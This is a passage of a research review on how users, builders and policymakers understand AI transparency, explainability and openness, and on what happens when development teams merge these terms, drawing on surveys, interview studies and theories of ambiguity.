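In *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?*, Smith, Chopra and colleagues (2026) surveyed 250 users of generative AI tools such as chatbots, 94 people who build such tools, and 56 policymakers who work on AI regulation or advise on it. The survey ran from October 2025 to April 2026.

Respondents chose from a list of six the two things that matter most to them when they use these tools. Accuracy and privacy were the most common choices in all three groups. Respondents also chose up to two goals that transparency should achieve. Protecting privacy was among the top two in every group. The other top goal was safety and reliability among users and policymakers, and fairness among builders.

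Smith and colleagues conclude that developers, users and policymakers have a similar understanding of what transparency means, but the answers support only the claim that the groups want similar things from it. Even so, developers were more likely than users to care about understanding how a tool works. About a third of policymakers prioritised knowing when AI is involved, compared with 13–15% of users and developers. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires this kind of disclosure, so the law matches policymakers' priorities better than users'.

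The survey then listed 13 features. People encounter six of them while using a tool: labels on AI output, plain-language explanations, confidence indicators, usage limits, citations of sources, and system prompts. The other seven concern governance: information about training data, public documentation, reports on social impact, independent audits, benchmarks, privacy information, and recourse (a way to challenge an output or ask for a review). Respondents rated how important each feature was and said whether a tool they used had it.

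To measure unmet needs, the researchers converted each feature's importance score to a scale from 0 to 100 and subtracted the percentage of people who said the feature was available. If a feature scored 80 for importance and half the people said their tool had it, the gap would be 30.

| | Users | Builders | Policymakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average importance of the 13 features | 81.9 | 83.7 | 83.2 |
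| Average availability | 46.9% | 65.1% | 60.2% |
| Average gap | 35 | 17 | 22 |
| Say current practice reflects their needs very well | 28% | 53% | 49% |
| Know of model cards | 32% | 76% | 70% |

(The gaps here are the ones in the paper's main text. A note to one of its charts, which also supplies the importance and availability figures, gives 35.6, 19.4 and 23.0. The order is the same either way.)

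Developers, users and policymakers consider the features about equally important, but users see fewer of them in the tools they use. Users therefore have larger gaps between how important they consider a feature and how often they see it. Their largest gap was 55 points, for indicators of how confident a system is in its answer. Developers and policymakers also wanted these indicators and often couldn't find them, but their gaps were about 30 points.

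Users and builders may have had different tools in mind, or builders may know better where to look. Smith and colleagues favour the second explanation for privacy information, which 80% of builders but only 66% of users said was available. Model cards are a clearer case, because most users have never heard of them. A builder who has published a model card and a user who doesn't know model cards exist could define transparency the same way and still disagree about whether the company is transparent. Under the working definition used here, the user has the stronger argument, because the information hasn't reached users in a form they can understand.

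The paper also interprets the gaps as a sign of power, because builders have more say over which features get built. That is plausible, but the survey didn't examine how people decided which features to build.

The gaps for governance are also less certain than the rest, because the calculation includes only people who thought they knew the answer. Of the 400 respondents, 121 didn't know whether their tool had independent audits, and 112 didn't know about training data.

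The sample also has problems. All participants spoke English, and about two thirds lived in the United States or South Africa. The researchers recruited 290 people through Prolific, an online survey platform, and 110 through their own professional networks. The main text says that most builders came from Prolific, but the appendix says that most came from the networks. People recruited through the networks know researchers in AI governance and may have picked up similar ideas about transparency, which would make the groups look more alike.

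The survey also included only 56 policymakers. About 27 of them (49%) were very satisfied, and even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 13 points. The survey therefore can't show whether policymakers are less satisfied than builders, although the difference between users and the other two groups is large enough to take seriously.

### Thirteen builders in one company

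For *So There's a Catch-22 Here*, Naik, Passi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 employees of a large technology company about multi-agent systems, in which several AI agents divide up a task and send each other messages. All 13 had built such a system and used one at work. Eight had technical jobs, such as software developer, and five had jobs such as product manager or designer.

Their ideas of transparency covered much of the vocabulary in this report:

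| What builders wanted under "transparency" | Nearest term here |
|---|---|
| Publish the models, the code and everything needed to repeat the results | Openness |
| Tell users what the tool can't do | Transparency towards users |
| Let developers see what each agent knows at every step, so they can find bugs | Transparency towards developers |
| Show the agents' messages as a group chat or a diagram | Transparency, if the viewer can follow it |
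| Show how the system arrived at an answer | Explainability |
| Keep a log so that someone can work out what went wrong | Transparency that can support accountability |
| Measure whether the output is biased | None of them; this is closer to testing |

Two of these colleagues could promise a customer transparency, but one would publish the code and the other would list the tool's limits. They also disagreed about when to provide transparency. One builder thought it was too early to offer users much and wanted to concentrate on developers. Another wanted transparency from the start of development, including an account of whom the system affects.

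The "catch-22" in the title is one builder's view of how companies adopt multi-agent systems. A company needs transparency before it can trust such a system with important work. But when it first tries one, it mostly wants to know whether the system works, so it doesn't ask for transparency. Developers then have little reason to spend money on transparency early, and the company asks for it once it already depends on the system.

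A developer could avoid this catch-22 by first showing that the system works and adding transparency later. But the same builder said that customers "have to see what the system's doing" and expected them to say "prove it". If customers won't believe that a system works until they can see inside it, developers need some transparency to make the first sale. And if developers add a log only after a failure, it won't contain a record of that failure.

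The 13 interviews can't show how common any of these meanings is, even within the company. The meanings may also vary less than the interviews suggest. Naik and colleagues asked directly about transparency in only one question, and then looked for it in what people said about other subjects, such as debugging. Some builders may have been describing what they wanted from a system without meaning to define transparency.

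### Fourteen definitions of explainability

Explainability has a similar problem. Habiba, Habib and colleagues (2024), in *How do ML practitioners perceive explainability?*, interviewed 14 practitioners from 11 companies, nine of them German, and asked each to define the term. The researchers sorted the answers into four kinds. Five people described explainability in terms of transparency and trust, and six in terms of understanding a system's decisions or improving the model. Two talked about insight into how the model works, and one about safety and avoiding bias. (The paper's text and table place a few people differently. These counts follow the text, with each person counted once.)

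Several answers aren't really definitions. One practitioner said explainability "contributes to establishing trust in new applications", which is a reason to want it. That practitioner might agree completely with a colleague who defined explainability as showing why a model made a prediction. The four categories therefore mix disagreements about what explainability is with different views of what it is good for.

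Habiba and colleagues suggest that a person's job influences how they define the term. Their sample of 14 gives this only weak support, because the eight data scientists gave answers in three of the four categories and most other jobs had only one participant. The intended audience may matter more. Some participants were thinking of engineers who need to fix a model, and others of customers who need to understand a result. Ten of the 14 said it was hard to explain their systems to people without technical training.

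The interviews also contain a likely case of explainability being confused with openness. When the researchers asked what people have to give up to make a system explainable, nine participants mentioned security or privacy. One described a system for detecting fraudulent car insurance claims, where a detailed explanation could teach fraudsters how to avoid detection, which is a risk of explainability itself. Another worried that too much transparency "could mean access to training code, algorithms, and data" and make attacks easier, but that is a risk of openness. A team that confuses these risks might refuse to give explanations because of a danger that comes mainly from releasing code and data.

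### Experts in ten countries

For *Lost in Translation* (2026), Oguine, Oguine and colleagues interviewed 14 experts from ten countries, including Kenya, Bangladesh, New Zealand, Jamaica and France. They asked each expert to define bias, explainability, fairness, transparency and privacy "based on your cultural context".

The experts generally treated transparency as a basis for trust and accountability, and thought technical disclosure was not enough. One described farmers who wanted to know how an AI tool could predict rain. Nobody could explain it, so the farmers became uncomfortable about sharing their data. For explainability, the experts wanted explanations in local languages with familiar examples. One complained that a system gives confident answers that people can check only if they already know the answer.

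The paper places the farmers' story under transparency, but the story is mainly about a missing explanation. The experts were also asked about "explainability", while the findings report what they said about "explicability". Under the definitions used here, explicability would also cover who is responsible for the system, which that part of the findings hardly discusses.

It is hard to tell how much of this variation is cultural. Participants were asked to answer from their own culture, which encourages them to look for differences. No country had more than three participants, and most had one, so a personal opinion can easily look like a national one. The paper also attributes a remark about what "we" say in Māori culture to a participant listed under Bangladesh, so some quotations may be matched to the wrong country.

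Some of the same views came up in a focus group of users that Smith and colleagues held after their survey. About two thirds of the participants were from the United States. When one described wanting to know where personal data goes, the next questions were "Who is going to hold them responsible?" and to whom they are accountable. Linking transparency to accountability may be common among people who have little control over a technology, wherever they live.

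### How the question changes the answer

People can agree that a system should be transparent but want different information about it. At the bank that uses a formula to decide on loans, a refused applicant, the developer and the regulator might all agree that the system should be transparent, and that transparency should make it fair and protect people's data. But the applicant might want the reason for the refusal, the developer a log of the calculation, and the regulator test results for different groups of borrowers.

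This explains some of the conflict between the survey and the interviews. People who want different things done can still give the same answer to a question about goals. Smith and colleagues also supplied the possible answers, so a builder who thinks of transparency as a way to find bugs would have had to choose something else from the list. Because the 13 features include explanations and recourse, Smith and colleagues had counted explainability and some of accountability as part of transparency before anyone answered.

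People can also agree that transparency is important without knowing what it is. For *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI*, Bjelogrlic, Espinhal Amaro and colleagues (2026) ran six workshops at Geneva University Hospitals with health professionals, patients, students and other staff. Before the first workshop, 13 of the 29 participants had never come across the idea of AI transparency, yet 25 rated it important or very important. At least nine of those 13 must therefore have given it one of these ratings.

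The workshops then moved from open questions to a set of cards, each naming a possible requirement. Participants most often chose the right to ask for a human to review an automated decision, which 84% called essential, compared with 68% for explaining the main factors in a decision. A right to review lets patients act on information but doesn't provide it, and would fit better under accountability. Participants were volunteers from one hospital, and the researchers don't claim that these priorities apply elsewhere.

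Some surveys avoid confusion by defining the terms for everyone. Jakesch, Buçinca and colleagues (2022), in *How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI*, compared a representative sample of the US public with AI practitioners and with crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online. Every respondent could read the same explanation of each value. The survey described a transparent system as one that "produces decisions that people can understand" and whose developers try to show users why and how it made them. Roberts and Zarrin (2025), in *From Values to Frameworks*, reproduce this wording in their study of practitioners.

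That definition is very close to explainability. Respondents who think transparency means publishing the sources of training data had to rate the importance of something else. The survey can therefore show how much different groups value understandable decisions, but not whether they would have defined transparency the same way.

Jakesch and colleagues had good reason to do this, since they wanted to compare priorities. They tested their explanations on 320 people in four pilot studies and changed the words that people found confusing. "Non-maleficence" became "safety", and "autonomy" became "human autonomy" so that nobody would think of self-driving cars. They dropped "trust" because it overlapped with values such as transparency and accountability. Each change made the answers easier to compare, but also removed some of the confusion that would arise outside a survey.

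The choice of definition may also affect which groups seem to disagree. In this survey, practitioners rated transparency as less important than the public did. In the survey by Smith and colleagues, builders rated the 13 features slightly higher than users did. The two results are compatible because the first concerns understandable decisions, while the second is an average that includes audits and privacy information. The samples also differed, and the surveys took place years apart.

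Small changes in wording can affect answers even within one survey. Smith and colleagues asked everyone to imagine asking a chatbot for the location of the magnetic north pole, and to choose the most useful kinds of transparency. Users also got a second scenario, about a headache that had lasted four hours. The share of users who chose a statement of the system's limits rose from 12% in the first scenario to 44% in the second. The researchers reasonably attribute this to the higher stakes, but the statement had also changed. In the first scenario it warned against relying on the system for "final academic claims", which is little use to someone looking for the pole, while in the second it told users to consult a medical professional.

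When builders were given a second scenario, about choosing a model for a product, the average number of governance features among their three choices rose from 0.85 to 1.19. The professional task probably had some effect on their priorities, but the shorter list of features could account for part of the increase. The second list omitted AI labels and system prompts, two features that people meet while using a tool. In the first scenario, respondents as a whole had used an average of about 0.3 of their three choices on those two. If builders did the same, they had to move about 0.3 choices elsewhere, compared with a total increase of 0.34.

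Comparing group averages hides disagreement within each group. If half the builders and half the users think transparency means publishing code, and the rest think it means giving reasons, the two groups will have identical results, but a builder and a user picked at random will disagree half the time. The survey's finding that the groups are similar on average is therefore compatible with Naik and colleagues' finding that individuals within one group differ.

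Interviews have the opposite bias. They can make people seem to disagree more than they do, because each person talks about whatever comes to mind and nobody asks whether they also accept what the last person said. The builder who wanted to publish code might also have agreed that users should know a tool's limits. Researchers could test this more fairly by asking people from each group for their own definition, then showing them everyone else's and asking which they accept. The Geneva workshops come closest to this, but they concerned one hospital and didn't compare professions.

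### What people say and what they decide

A shared definition may make little difference if people don't use it when they make decisions. Roberts and Zarrin gave ethical dilemmas to 11 people who develop, market or sell AI agents, expecting them to weigh 12 values, including transparency, fairness and accountability. Most participants rarely mentioned these values. They reasoned from the law, company policy or the interests of the business, and some concentrated on technical safeguards. A minority made openly moral arguments.

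In one dilemma, a purchasing agent starts to favour suppliers with lower emissions because its provider has added a new measure of sustainability. The customer's costs rise, and the customer thinks there is a bug. Under the definition of transparency in the study's appendix, the provider could have the agent explain each order. But the customer also needs to know that the provider changed the agent's goals, which an explanation listing price, delivery time and emissions might not mention. A practitioner who said that the provider should phone the customer would be recommending transparency without using the word.

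The study classified the answers according to one person's interpretation, and the dilemmas were hypothetical. The other studies also rely on self-report. None of them compares how developers define a term with what they then build, so they can't rule out that a developer who defines transparency as a way to find bugs still writes excellent instructions for users.

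## What happens when a development team does not separate the terms?

A proper answer would require comparing two similar teams, one that treated openness, transparency and explainability as a single value and one that kept them apart. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison, or even a case study of one team that merged all three. The evidence is therefore indirect. Most of it comes from interviews in which people described their own work, and the interviewers were usually studying a different question.

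Suppose the bank's managers tell the developers of its loan formula to make the system "open, transparent and explainable", and the developers treat this as one task. They choose a job they know how to do, adding reasons to the refusal letters, and give it to the person who writes the letters. They try the letters on a few applicants, who understand them, and mark the whole task as finished.

The letters now explain refusals, but the bank is no more open or transparent about anything else. Nobody suggested publishing the formula, so the developers never discussed whether doing so would help people game the system.

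In this story, conflating the terms affects which tasks the team chooses, who is responsible for them, what the team tests and which trade-offs it notices. Studies of real teams offer some evidence about each of these effects, but none examines all four in one team.

### Which tasks the team chooses

The closest thing to a direct observation of people conflating the terms comes from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. For *AI Ethics Principles in Practice*, Sanderson, Douglas and colleagues (2021) interviewed 21 of its scientists and engineers about the Australian government's eight AI principles. Each participant received a summary of the principles beforehand and picked the three or four that mattered most in their work.

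One of the eight is "transparency and explainability", and the summary defines the two terms differently. Transparency requires disclosure, so that people know when an AI system significantly affects them and can find out when they are dealing with one. Explainability covers what the system is doing and why.

The principle of transparency and explainability came up in 18 of the 21 interviews, and most participants talked about explaining a system's decisions. Sanderson and colleagues observed that participants often treated transparency and explainability as interchangeable, and often took the principle to mean only explainability.

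In the answers that Sanderson and colleagues report, participants largely overlooked telling people that a system affects them. The closest example is a researcher who wanted clients to be honest about whether they had followed the system's recommendations. The paper's own advice on the principle includes confidence figures, diagrams of how a system reached a decision, better documentation and simplified models, but it also lacks a way to notify the people affected.

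Participants treated openness as part of transparency. One said that transparency "has to do with an open science," by which they meant letting other researchers reproduce the results. Participants also discussed releasing source code and using public datasets. Their discussion of transparency therefore included openness, which the government's summary doesn't mention, but almost entirely left out half of what the summary covers.

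The interviews are good evidence of how the participants understood the principle. We can only infer that their systems failed to notify anyone, because Sanderson and colleagues didn't examine the systems. Some participants worked on ecosystems or drones, where there may be nobody obvious to notify. Others built tools for clients, who might notify people themselves. The government had also put both terms in one heading, which encourages people to treat them as the same thing, although the summary underneath distinguished them.

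Varanasi and Goyal (2023), in *It is currently hodgepodge*, report a clearer case of a team treating transparency and explainability as the same thing. They interviewed 23 practitioners in 10 organisations. One, a user experience researcher in finance, recalled that the team had first decided to "strive for transparency by adding a lot of explanations" of the model's outputs. User feedback later convinced the team that too many explanations had led people to trust the feature inappropriately.

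In this case, the team wanted transparency but built explainability, and the researcher describes both the choice and the result. It is uncertain whether a clearer idea of transparency would have helped. The team might have told users about the model's limits instead, which could have made users more cautious. But a team with perfect definitions could also write too many explanations.

When a principle covers several things, a team might favor explanations because engineers can download software that produces them. Three of Varanasi and Goyal's participants gave less priority to values that seemed abstract and had no baseline to measure against. Varanasi and Goyal contrast interpretability, which has established techniques, with "non-maleficence" (not doing harm), which doesn't. No program can work out whom a bank ought to notify about its formula, so a team can easily leave that job out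 when it falls under the same heading as explanations.

This account is limited because explainability is easy only compared with some other goals. Most of the 23 practitioners were comfortable with privacy and security but less familiar with explainability. Two who proposed techniques for interpreting models found that their colleagues preferred easier goals, such as accuracy. A merged heading may lead a team to work on explanations, but the team can still decide that even those take too much effort.

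### Who is responsible

The BBC offers the best view of what happens when many departments share one broad principle. Cools (2025), in *Navigating the responsible AI landscape*, interviewed 22 of its staff in late 2023, mainly about the systems that recommend programmes, and held a workshop with six people. The departments connected "transparency and explainability" with quite different work:

| Department | What the principle meant in its work |
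|---|---|
| Editorial | Making sure that recommendations fit the BBC's standards, such as accuracy and impartiality |
| Technical | Understanding and improving the algorithms, and recording decisions and sources of data |
| Design | Giving audiences labels such as "Why you're seeing this" |
| Legal | Checking documentation and data against laws such as the GDPR |
| Leadership | Protecting the BBC's reputation, and deciding what it should disclose |

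Some of this work has little to do with either term. An editor described a system that recommended a light-hearted programme about liposuction after a serious documentary on eating disorders. The editor objected to the choice of programme, so the remedy was a better recommendation, not a label explaining the one the system had made.

When Cools asked who was responsible for transparency and explainability, some people suggested the editorial policy staff, others the responsible AI group, and others the lawyers. One person had "no idea who's responsible now". Another said "everyone's responsibility leads to nobody's responsibility". A third said some colleagues didn't think about explaining their use of AI until the prototype stage.

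The interviews establish that the departments saw the principle differently and that people were unsure who owned it, but not that the first caused the second. The broad heading may explain the uncertainty. It is obvious at the BBC who writes the label and who checks compliance with the GDPR, but there may be no good answer to who is responsible for "transparency and explainability", because the heading covers five jobs.

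The BBC also didn't have a governance framework covering all its uses of AI until January 2024, after the interviews, so people might have been just as unsure who was responsible for fairness or safety. The person with "no idea" hadn't worked on AI projects at the BBC. Much of the work did have owners in practice. Designers wrote the labels, technical staff logged their decisions, and a member of a technical team said that legal and editorial colleagues checked whether the team's work was explainable.

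Cools concludes that the different interpretations cause friction and inconsistency across the organisation. The paper describes these differences in detail but gives no clear example of a dispute that began because two departments understood the words differently. Although the interviews covered the definition of each term, the results treat "T&E" as a single category, so they can't show whether, for example, explainability had a clear owner and transparency didn't.

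Teams can also divide the work badly even when they understand a term well. Privacy was among the most familiar values in Varanasi and Goyal's interviews, yet one technical manager had become "the face of privacy" for a team and had to teach everyone else about it. Others took on ethical work because nobody else would, often without official credit. In the finance team, the user experience researcher had to report that the explanations had backfired.

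### What counts as finished

A team that treats two aims as one can test one and believe it has tested both. One example is a project that was building a statistical tool to detect social marginalisation. It was one of three Finnish healthcare projects that *This is Just a Prototype* (Vakkuri, Kemell and colleagues, 2020) studied through interviews with eight developers and managers. The project's coordinator called the tool's method "a very transparent algorithm", because the team understood it and could show what affected each part.

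In the terms used here, the tool was interpretable to its developers. Whether it was transparent depends on who else needed to understand it. A colleague on the project thought a mistake might misdirect a region's funds or lead a school to take useless action, so officials and teachers also had an interest in the tool. Vakkuri and colleagues found that none of the three teams had discussed how its system might affect people like them.

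If "transparent" means that the developers understand the system, they can test it by asking themselves, but they would have to ask a school to find out whether it understands the tool. The study doesn't mention anyone asking a school, but it also doesn't show that the team skipped this step because of how it understood the word. The team was building a prototype and may have planned to consult schools later. The interviews were in Finnish, and Vakkuri and colleagues warn that words such as "transparency" may have different connotations in that language.

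Understanding an algorithm can also give a team false confidence in its results. A consultant on the same project said that because the algorithms did the calculations, the tool "doesn't really make mistakes". The bank's formula also calculated correctly when the bank refused the applicant with the outdated debt record, and nobody could have caught that error by studying the formula.

The other two projects also neglected testing, though nobody seems to have called their systems transparent, so it is harder to blame weak testing on conflating the terms. Both relied on ready-made components that the developers didn't fully understand. Only one of the two, a speech recognition tool for diagnosis, had taken steps to monitor errors in use. None of the three projects had a plan for dealing with unexpected behaviour after release.

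All three teams did well at transparency of development, which Vakkuri and colleagues distinguish from transparency of the system. Their documentation and version control (software that records every change to the code) showed who had changed what, and when. Without the distinction between the two kinds of transparency, the speech recognition team could have claimed to be transparent because it kept careful records, even though it used a model it couldn't explain.

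An earlier study by the same group, *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* (2019), applied the distinction to five companies. All five were concerned about both kinds of transparency, but their actions varied widely. Four took clear steps to make development transparent, mainly by documenting the code. The researchers drew the distinction when they analysed the interviews, so the study doesn't show whether companies that drew it themselves would have acted differently.

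Two participants at CSIRO had the same problem with contestability, the chance to challenge a decision. One interpreted it as the ability to understand the system's decisions. The other, who worked on autonomous systems, talked about logs, which the team could check if someone complained that a machine had collected data where it shouldn't have. Good logs would help to settle such a complaint, but they don't oblige anyone to hear it, so a team that counts them as contestability could decide too soon that it has met the principle.

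### A team that separated four kinds of explanation

The most detailed case is a Scandinavian company of about 30 employees that built AI for public healthcare. For *Situated Accountability* (Henriksen, Enni and Bechmann, 2021), Henriksen followed the company's developers from late 2018 to early 2020. Henriksen worked alongside them daily for about six months, attended meetings and conducted more than 20 formal interviews. This is stronger evidence than a single interview with each person, because Henriksen could see the developers change their minds.

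The company started with one broad idea of explanation. Its model predicted illnesses, and the developers wanted to show clinicians the reasons for each prediction. The manager felt that the GDPR was part of the reason to do this, because clinicians could then justify their decisions to patients. In practice, the developers mostly wanted to build a useful product that clinicians would trust. After experimenting for a long time, they settled on a technique that traces a prediction back through the model and estimates how much each input contributed to it.

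The developers watched clinicians at work and realised that the system's explanations gave the clinicians more to read. The system was supposed to save time, but reading the explanations could use up the time it saved.

Second, the explanations described how the model represented a patient, which could differ from what a doctor needed to know. The chief engineer gave the example of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. If pulse and blood pressure always vary together in the training data, the model may put all the weight on one, even though they matter equally.

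A small made-up example shows why. Suppose each measurement is a number of points away from normal, and the two are always equal. One model could use this formula:

risk = 1 × pulse + 0 × blood pressure

Another could use this one:

risk = 0.5 × pulse + 0.5 × blood pressure

For a patient who is 4 points from normal on both measurements, the first model gives 4 + 0 = 4 and the second gives 2 + 2 = 4. The models always agree, but an explanation of the first shows blood pressure contributing nothing. That explanation is faithful to the model, but it could mislead a doctor into concluding that the patient's blood pressure doesn't matter.

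The same technique turned out to be very useful to the developers themselves. It helped them find faults in their models and decide which inputs to include in training. After these experiences, they stopped thinking of explanation as one thing and distinguished four purposes:

| Purpose | Who needs it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Make the model understandable and usable | Clinicians | The developers became less committed to it |
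| Trace results and errors | Clinicians | The paper describes no particular tool for this |
| Understand, debug and improve the model | Developers | The explanations worked well |
| Assess the model in an audit | Auditors | The paper describes no audit that used the explanations |

The company relied less on explanations for clinicians and found a use for the technique in development. If the developers had kept a single goal called "explanation", they might have concluded that the technique had failed, or given it to clinicians because it worked well for debugging. This is an inference, since Henriksen and colleagues don't report what the company would have done otherwise.

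It is also unclear how much difference the distinction made. The developers drew it after they had seen the problems, so it may only describe a decision they were already making. Around the same time, the company moved from systems that advised doctors on a diagnosis to small services that would, for example, automatically start the tests for a likely illness. The director thought that explanations would be less necessary for these services. The change of product gave the company less reason to explain diagnoses, whatever it meant by "explanation".

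The case also concerns the different meanings of one term. The developers didn't separate openness from transparency, or transparency from explainability. Still, their first idea of explanation resembles a merged value in that it covered several audiences, and success with one audience was little evidence of success with the others.

None of the four purposes mentions patients, which shows that even a careful list can leave someone out. The manager had originally seen explanations as something clinicians could pass on to patients. Once explanations for clinicians lost priority, patients may have lost this indirect way to learn the reasons for their treatment. Henriksen and colleagues are concerned about this and argue that developers need better incentives to be accountable to patients.

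### Which trade-offs the team notices

In theory, a team that treats two aims as one can't weigh them against each other, so conflating the terms should hide trade-offs. The CSIRO interviews only partly support this, because participants who were discussing a merged principle still noticed trade-offs. One said that a team may choose a "transparent and explainable" method over a black box that performs better. Another had worked on projects that did this and accepted slightly lower performance. Others noted that releasing source code takes time and money and usually makes the code less valuable commercially.

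But the trade-offs they noticed were with accuracy and money, which lie outside the principle. A conflict between two parts of the principle is easier to miss. Naik and colleagues, who interviewed builders of multi-agent systems, note that the detail developers need may overwhelm users, while a simple summary for users may leave out what an auditor needs. A team that aims for "more transparency" could improve it for one group and reduce it for another without realising it had made a choice.

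But people can discover such conflicts without new definitions. BBC staff worried that "radical" transparency would overload colleagues and audiences. One designer was working on four levels of disclosure, ranging from basic information to raw data access for specialists. Although the BBC still used the merged heading, the designer had in effect separated the audiences.

A CSIRO participant who worked with Indigenous communities also found a compromise by considering a project's data and methods separately. Making data available to everyone can conflict with a community's ownership of it, so the participant suggested that the methods for analysing and presenting the data could be open even if the data was not. Someone who asked only whether the project was "open" might have missed this option.

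By contrast, BigScience, the collaboration that made the language model BLOOM, named several values separately from the start. In its request for time on a French public supercomputer, it emphasised openness, inclusion and responsibility (Akiki, Pistilli and colleagues, 2022, *BigScience*). Participants then wrote an ethical charter that distinguishes intrinsic values, which are lasting goals, from extrinsic values, which are replaceable means of reaching them. For example, inclusivity, which the charter describes as a sense of belonging and feeling welcome, is a goal, and working across disciplines is a means to it.

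The BLOOM team treated openness and responsibility as separate values, so it had to consider what to do when they conflicted. As a result, BLOOM's licence lets people download the model but forbids certain harmful uses. A team that treated openness as responsible by definition might not have seen any need to balance the two.

The link between the charter and the licence is plausible, but Akiki and colleagues don't demonstrate it. They say that working groups later reused the charter's values and developed them for their own problems, and they list the charter and the licence as products of the same ethical and legal work. They don't identify a decision that would have gone differently under a vaguer charter. They were also members of the project, so they may be inclined to see its charter as influential.

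BigScience had other advantages over an ordinary development team. Philosophers and lawyers took part throughout, and 30 legal scholars spent a week studying the laws that might apply. The three values in its request also leave out transparency and explainability, so the case is better evidence about separating openness from responsibility than about separating openness from those two terms.

Separating the values was also hard work. Discussions of definitions became emotional, and the project alternated live meetings every two weeks with written comments on the charter. More people joined in once there was a first draft to react to. The project adopted the final version through a questionnaire to reach people with no time for ethical debates, but this left less room to discuss individual points.

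### Time, managers and money

All of these teams had other reasons to neglect transparency. The Finnish projects had little time and few resources. Developers of the speech recognition tool recognised that transparency could be important, but it wasn't a formal requirement, so their managers didn't pay for it and the developers did nothing about it. They understood the aim well enough, and better definitions alone would not have given them a budget for it.

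Deadlines also mattered in the 10 organisations. The user experience researcher in finance said that teams usually had to deliver within one or two months, so they started with privacy, which everyone knew, and came to explainability later. At one large technology company, the manager of an advisory programme on responsible AI called the company's arrangements "hodgepodge". Its internal web pages directed people to many different places, and some teams that needed help didn't know the programme existed.

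Precise requirements can fail for similar reasons. The Scandinavian company wanted an international certificate in information security, which has a detailed standard and an outside auditor. But its managers saw the preparation as something to finish so everyone could "get back to work". Henriksen and colleagues found little sign that the standard changed how the developers built AI. The developers also thought the auditors didn't understand their methods, so they had less reason to take the process seriously.

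Arguing about meanings also takes time. Varanasi and Goyal found that most conflicts over values arose while people were still interpreting those values, and that these conflicts often led teams to abandon the discussion. Requiring a busy team to define every term could therefore mean that it does no transparency work at all. But at one start-up, a data scientist organised a panel on explainability, and hearing how differently charities and government understood the word helped the team agree on its own approach.

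Time pressure and a merged principle could also reinforce each other. With a month left, the bank's developers would probably write the refusal letters first, however their managers had worded the principles. They could then honestly report that they had finished a single line for "open, transparent and explainable", whereas a plan with three separate lines would still have two unfinished, and a manager would have to fund that work or decide to drop it. This is an inference, because none of these researchers followed a team that received its principles in both forms.

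## Does loose wording help a team adapt, and does it weaken accountability?

A vague order such as "make the loan system open, transparent and explainable" makes it easy for a bank's developers to stop early, but it also leaves them room to learn what applicants want. When they start work, they may not know whether applicants want reasons for a decision, a chance to correct their records, or just someone to talk to. If their managers had ordered a particular kind of letter, the developers would have to produce it even if nobody read it.

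Four well-known theories explain how people can benefit from words or things with no single agreed meaning. They all date from before 1990 and none is about AI, so people can disagree about what they predict for a development team.

### The case for loose words

In *Essentially Contested Concepts*, Gallie (1956) asked why people never stop arguing about what counts as art, democracy or a Christian life. He imagined a sport, a bit like skittles, in which one team relies on fast bowling and another on straight bowling. There are no points or official judges, and the champions are the team that plays best. Supporters disagree about which team that is, and both sides have good reasons, because speed and direction both matter and people rank them differently. The argument can improve the game, since the fast team has to keep getting better to win over its rivals' supporters.

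Gallie called such concepts essentially contested. People must use the word to praise an achievement with several parts, which they can rank differently, and what counts as success must be open to unpredictable change. Each side must also know that others use the word differently, and have some idea why. Two more conditions distinguish a contested concept from a confusion in which people use one word for unrelated things. All sides must look back to a shared model, as many democrats do to the French Revolution, and their rivalry must plausibly help to sustain or improve what they value.

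"Openness" fits this description fairly well, because people on all sides appeal to open source software and know that they disagree. "Transparency" often doesn't fit it, since people may use the word without arguing over its meaning. The staff of Australia's science agency who used "transparency" and "explainability" interchangeably, for example, don't seem to have been defending one meaning against another. Gallie's theory offers them little support, because it predicts benefits for a team whose members know they disagree and argue about it. Even then, Gallie warns that a proper use of the word today gives "no sure guide" to its next use, which is a problem for people who have to build something.

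A team may be able to cooperate without having the argument. *Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects* (Star and Griesemer, 1989) studies the early decades of a zoology museum in Berkeley, California. Its director, Joseph Grinnell, wanted data for theories about species and their environments. Its patron, Annie Alexander, wanted a record of California's wildlife before it disappeared. Amateur collectors liked camping and conservation, trappers wanted money, and the university wanted prestige.

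These groups worked together because they shared things that each could use in its own way. For example, the collectors' maps of California showed trails and campsites, while the biologists' maps had the same outline but showed ecological zones. Star and Griesemer call such a shared thing a boundary object, which people use loosely when they work together and precisely when they work on their own. "Transparency" could be a boundary object in a company if lawyers, designers and engineers each gave it a precise meaning for their own work, as departments at the BBC partly did.

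But the museum also had strict rules. Grinnell required collectors to preserve each animal in a set way and record where and when they caught it in a standard format, though they didn't have to share his views on evolution. Star and Griesemer consider these methods one of two major reasons for the museum's success, alongside boundary objects. In *Ceci n'est pas un objet-frontière !* (2010), Star complained that later writers had concentrated on the flexibility and neglected the rest of the idea. A company with a shared word but no comparable rules for recording its work has copied only part of what made the museum succeed.

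The communication scholar Eric Eisenberg argued in 1984 that clarity isn't always the best policy for an organisation. A manager can use what he called strategic ambiguity, stating a goal loosely enough for people with different aims to support it. The bank's lawyers and engineers might all back "transparent lending", even though they would have disagreed over a detailed plan. *Strategic ambiguity in communicating public sector change* uses a case study of New Zealand's main science-funding agency to argue that ambiguity can also prompt varied and creative responses.

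Eisenberg also lists a less attractive effect of ambiguity, that it "preserves privileged positions". A workplace study summarised in the Institute for Public Relations' *Ambiguous Communication* similarly found that employees understood ambiguous messages the way their managers told them to, rather than coming up with their own interpretations. Jarzabkowski, Sillince and Shaw (2010) write that some organisational researchers see ambiguity as an obstacle to working together, while others see it as a resource. Both could be right, depending on whether the team listens when a junior developer suggests another meaning.

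Sociologists of technology say that a technology has "interpretive flexibility" when it can mean different things to different groups. In the 1980s, Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker applied the term to the high-wheeled bicycle, which athletic young men found exciting and many other people found dangerous. These views influenced its design, because people who worried about falling wanted a lower bicycle. This suggests that an AI team could rule out good designs by settling the meaning of "transparent" too early.

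Pinch and Bijker also wrote that such flexibility can end when a new design solves the problem, or when people merely become convinced that it has been solved, for instance by an advertisement promising that a bicycle is safe. A team that announces "our system is transparent" could end its own discussion in this second way.

### Designers who worked with conflicting values

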